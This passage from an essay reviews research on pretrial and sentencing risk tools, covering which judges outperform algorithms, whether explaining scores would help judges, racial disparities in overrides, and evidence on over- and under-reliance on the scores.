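Other evidence from courts is larger in scale but weaker in design. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Viljoen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found that courts that adopted risk tools imprisoned fewer people. The odds ratio was 0.63, which would lower an imprisonment rate of 50% to about 39%. Reoffending also fell slightly. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts that adopt a risk tool often already want to imprison fewer people.

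### Judges who did better than the tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations, and found that some did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how the economists tried to find out why.

The researchers collected facts from case reports that the algorithm had not used, including the defendant's race and address, any aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. They then trained a model to predict each judge's decisions. Adding the extra facts made the model better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting those of the others. This suggests that the successful judges used the extra facts consistently.

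The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did not predict misconduct especially well. This evidence is suggestive because there were only 62 judges, and the successful judges may also have differed in ways the case reports do not record.

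The facts that helped were not inputs to the algorithm, so a faithful explanation of it, such as a list of influential inputs, could not have supplied them. Adding the line "this score does not consider aggravating circumstances" might have reminded a judge to look for them in the file.

But such a line could do harm too. The judges who jailed people for an out-of-state address were also considering a fact the algorithm left out. "This score does not consider the defendant's address" would be equally true, and might have encouraged them to do so.

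The current charge raises the same problem for Rudin's suggestion that a readable formula would remind judges to consider facts the score leaves out, such as how serious the charge is. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges already give the current charge too much weight in bail decisions. These judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people too strictly when it was serious. Even a simple model of the judges' own past decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

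To use an omitted fact well, a judge has to know whether it improves on the score's prediction, and finding that out takes outcome data. A court could print a sentence such as "Among released defendants with this score, those with an out-of-state address missed court no more often than others." This would tell the judge what the score omits and report a result from a validation study. Many counties do not have enough cases at each score to make such a result reliable.

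Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia tended to depart from a sentencing tool according to the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race. Departures linked to the first three were mostly towards leniency, but black defendants received longer sentences. Explaining the tool would not reveal this pattern to a judge, because the pattern is in the judge's own decisions. Giving judges regular figures on their overrides, with the outcomes for each group, could reveal it.

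Explaining the score might reduce one racial disparity. Green and Chen cite research from Broward County, Florida, in which judges penalised black defendants more harshly than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category. A defendant just above the boundary is hardly riskier than one just below it. A sheet with the line "one point fewer would have meant a lower category" would make this clear, and researchers could test it by showing judges cases on either side of a boundary.

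### Whether judges rely on scores too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review finds little sign that judges defer too readily to a machine, though supporters and critics of explanations often assume that officials do. Judges often override recommendations, and the influence of Virginia's tool fell over the years. Green and Chen likewise report that judges in Kentucky and Virginia frequently rejected recommendations to release people. Overall, these tools have had at most a modest effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

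Relying too little on a tool is also a mistake when the tool predicts better than the person using it, and laboratory experiments on reoffending suggest that people do this. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi that the review cites, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In Alufaisan and colleagues' study, over half of the participants who saw a model's prediction and described how they had decided said they relied on the data and did not mention the model. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants would have done better if they had copied the score.

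Still, judges may override recommendations often without overriding the right ones. Automation bias could also be common in one kind of case, such as defendants with the highest possible score, and barely affect the average. The review cannot rule this out, because few studies make it possible to tell which of a judge's overrides were correct.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that they searched selectively and found high-quality studies of only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States. They cannot say whether the modest effects hold for risk scores in general or only for these tools. The PSA and COMPAS are also fairly simple. Users might trust a more accurate tool more, which could increase the danger of over-reliance.

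The review also cites research on how judges handle information, which may explain why both scores and explanations have so little effect. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a simple two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. Dhami later found the same pattern in records from two British courts. Other judges who said they weighed many facts when setting bail relied almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended.

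A judge who decides in this way will probably not work through nine factors and the points for each. The judge would be more likely to notice a single sentence about the fact that most affects the defendant's score, but somebody would have to choose that fact, and the choice could sway the decision as much as the score does.
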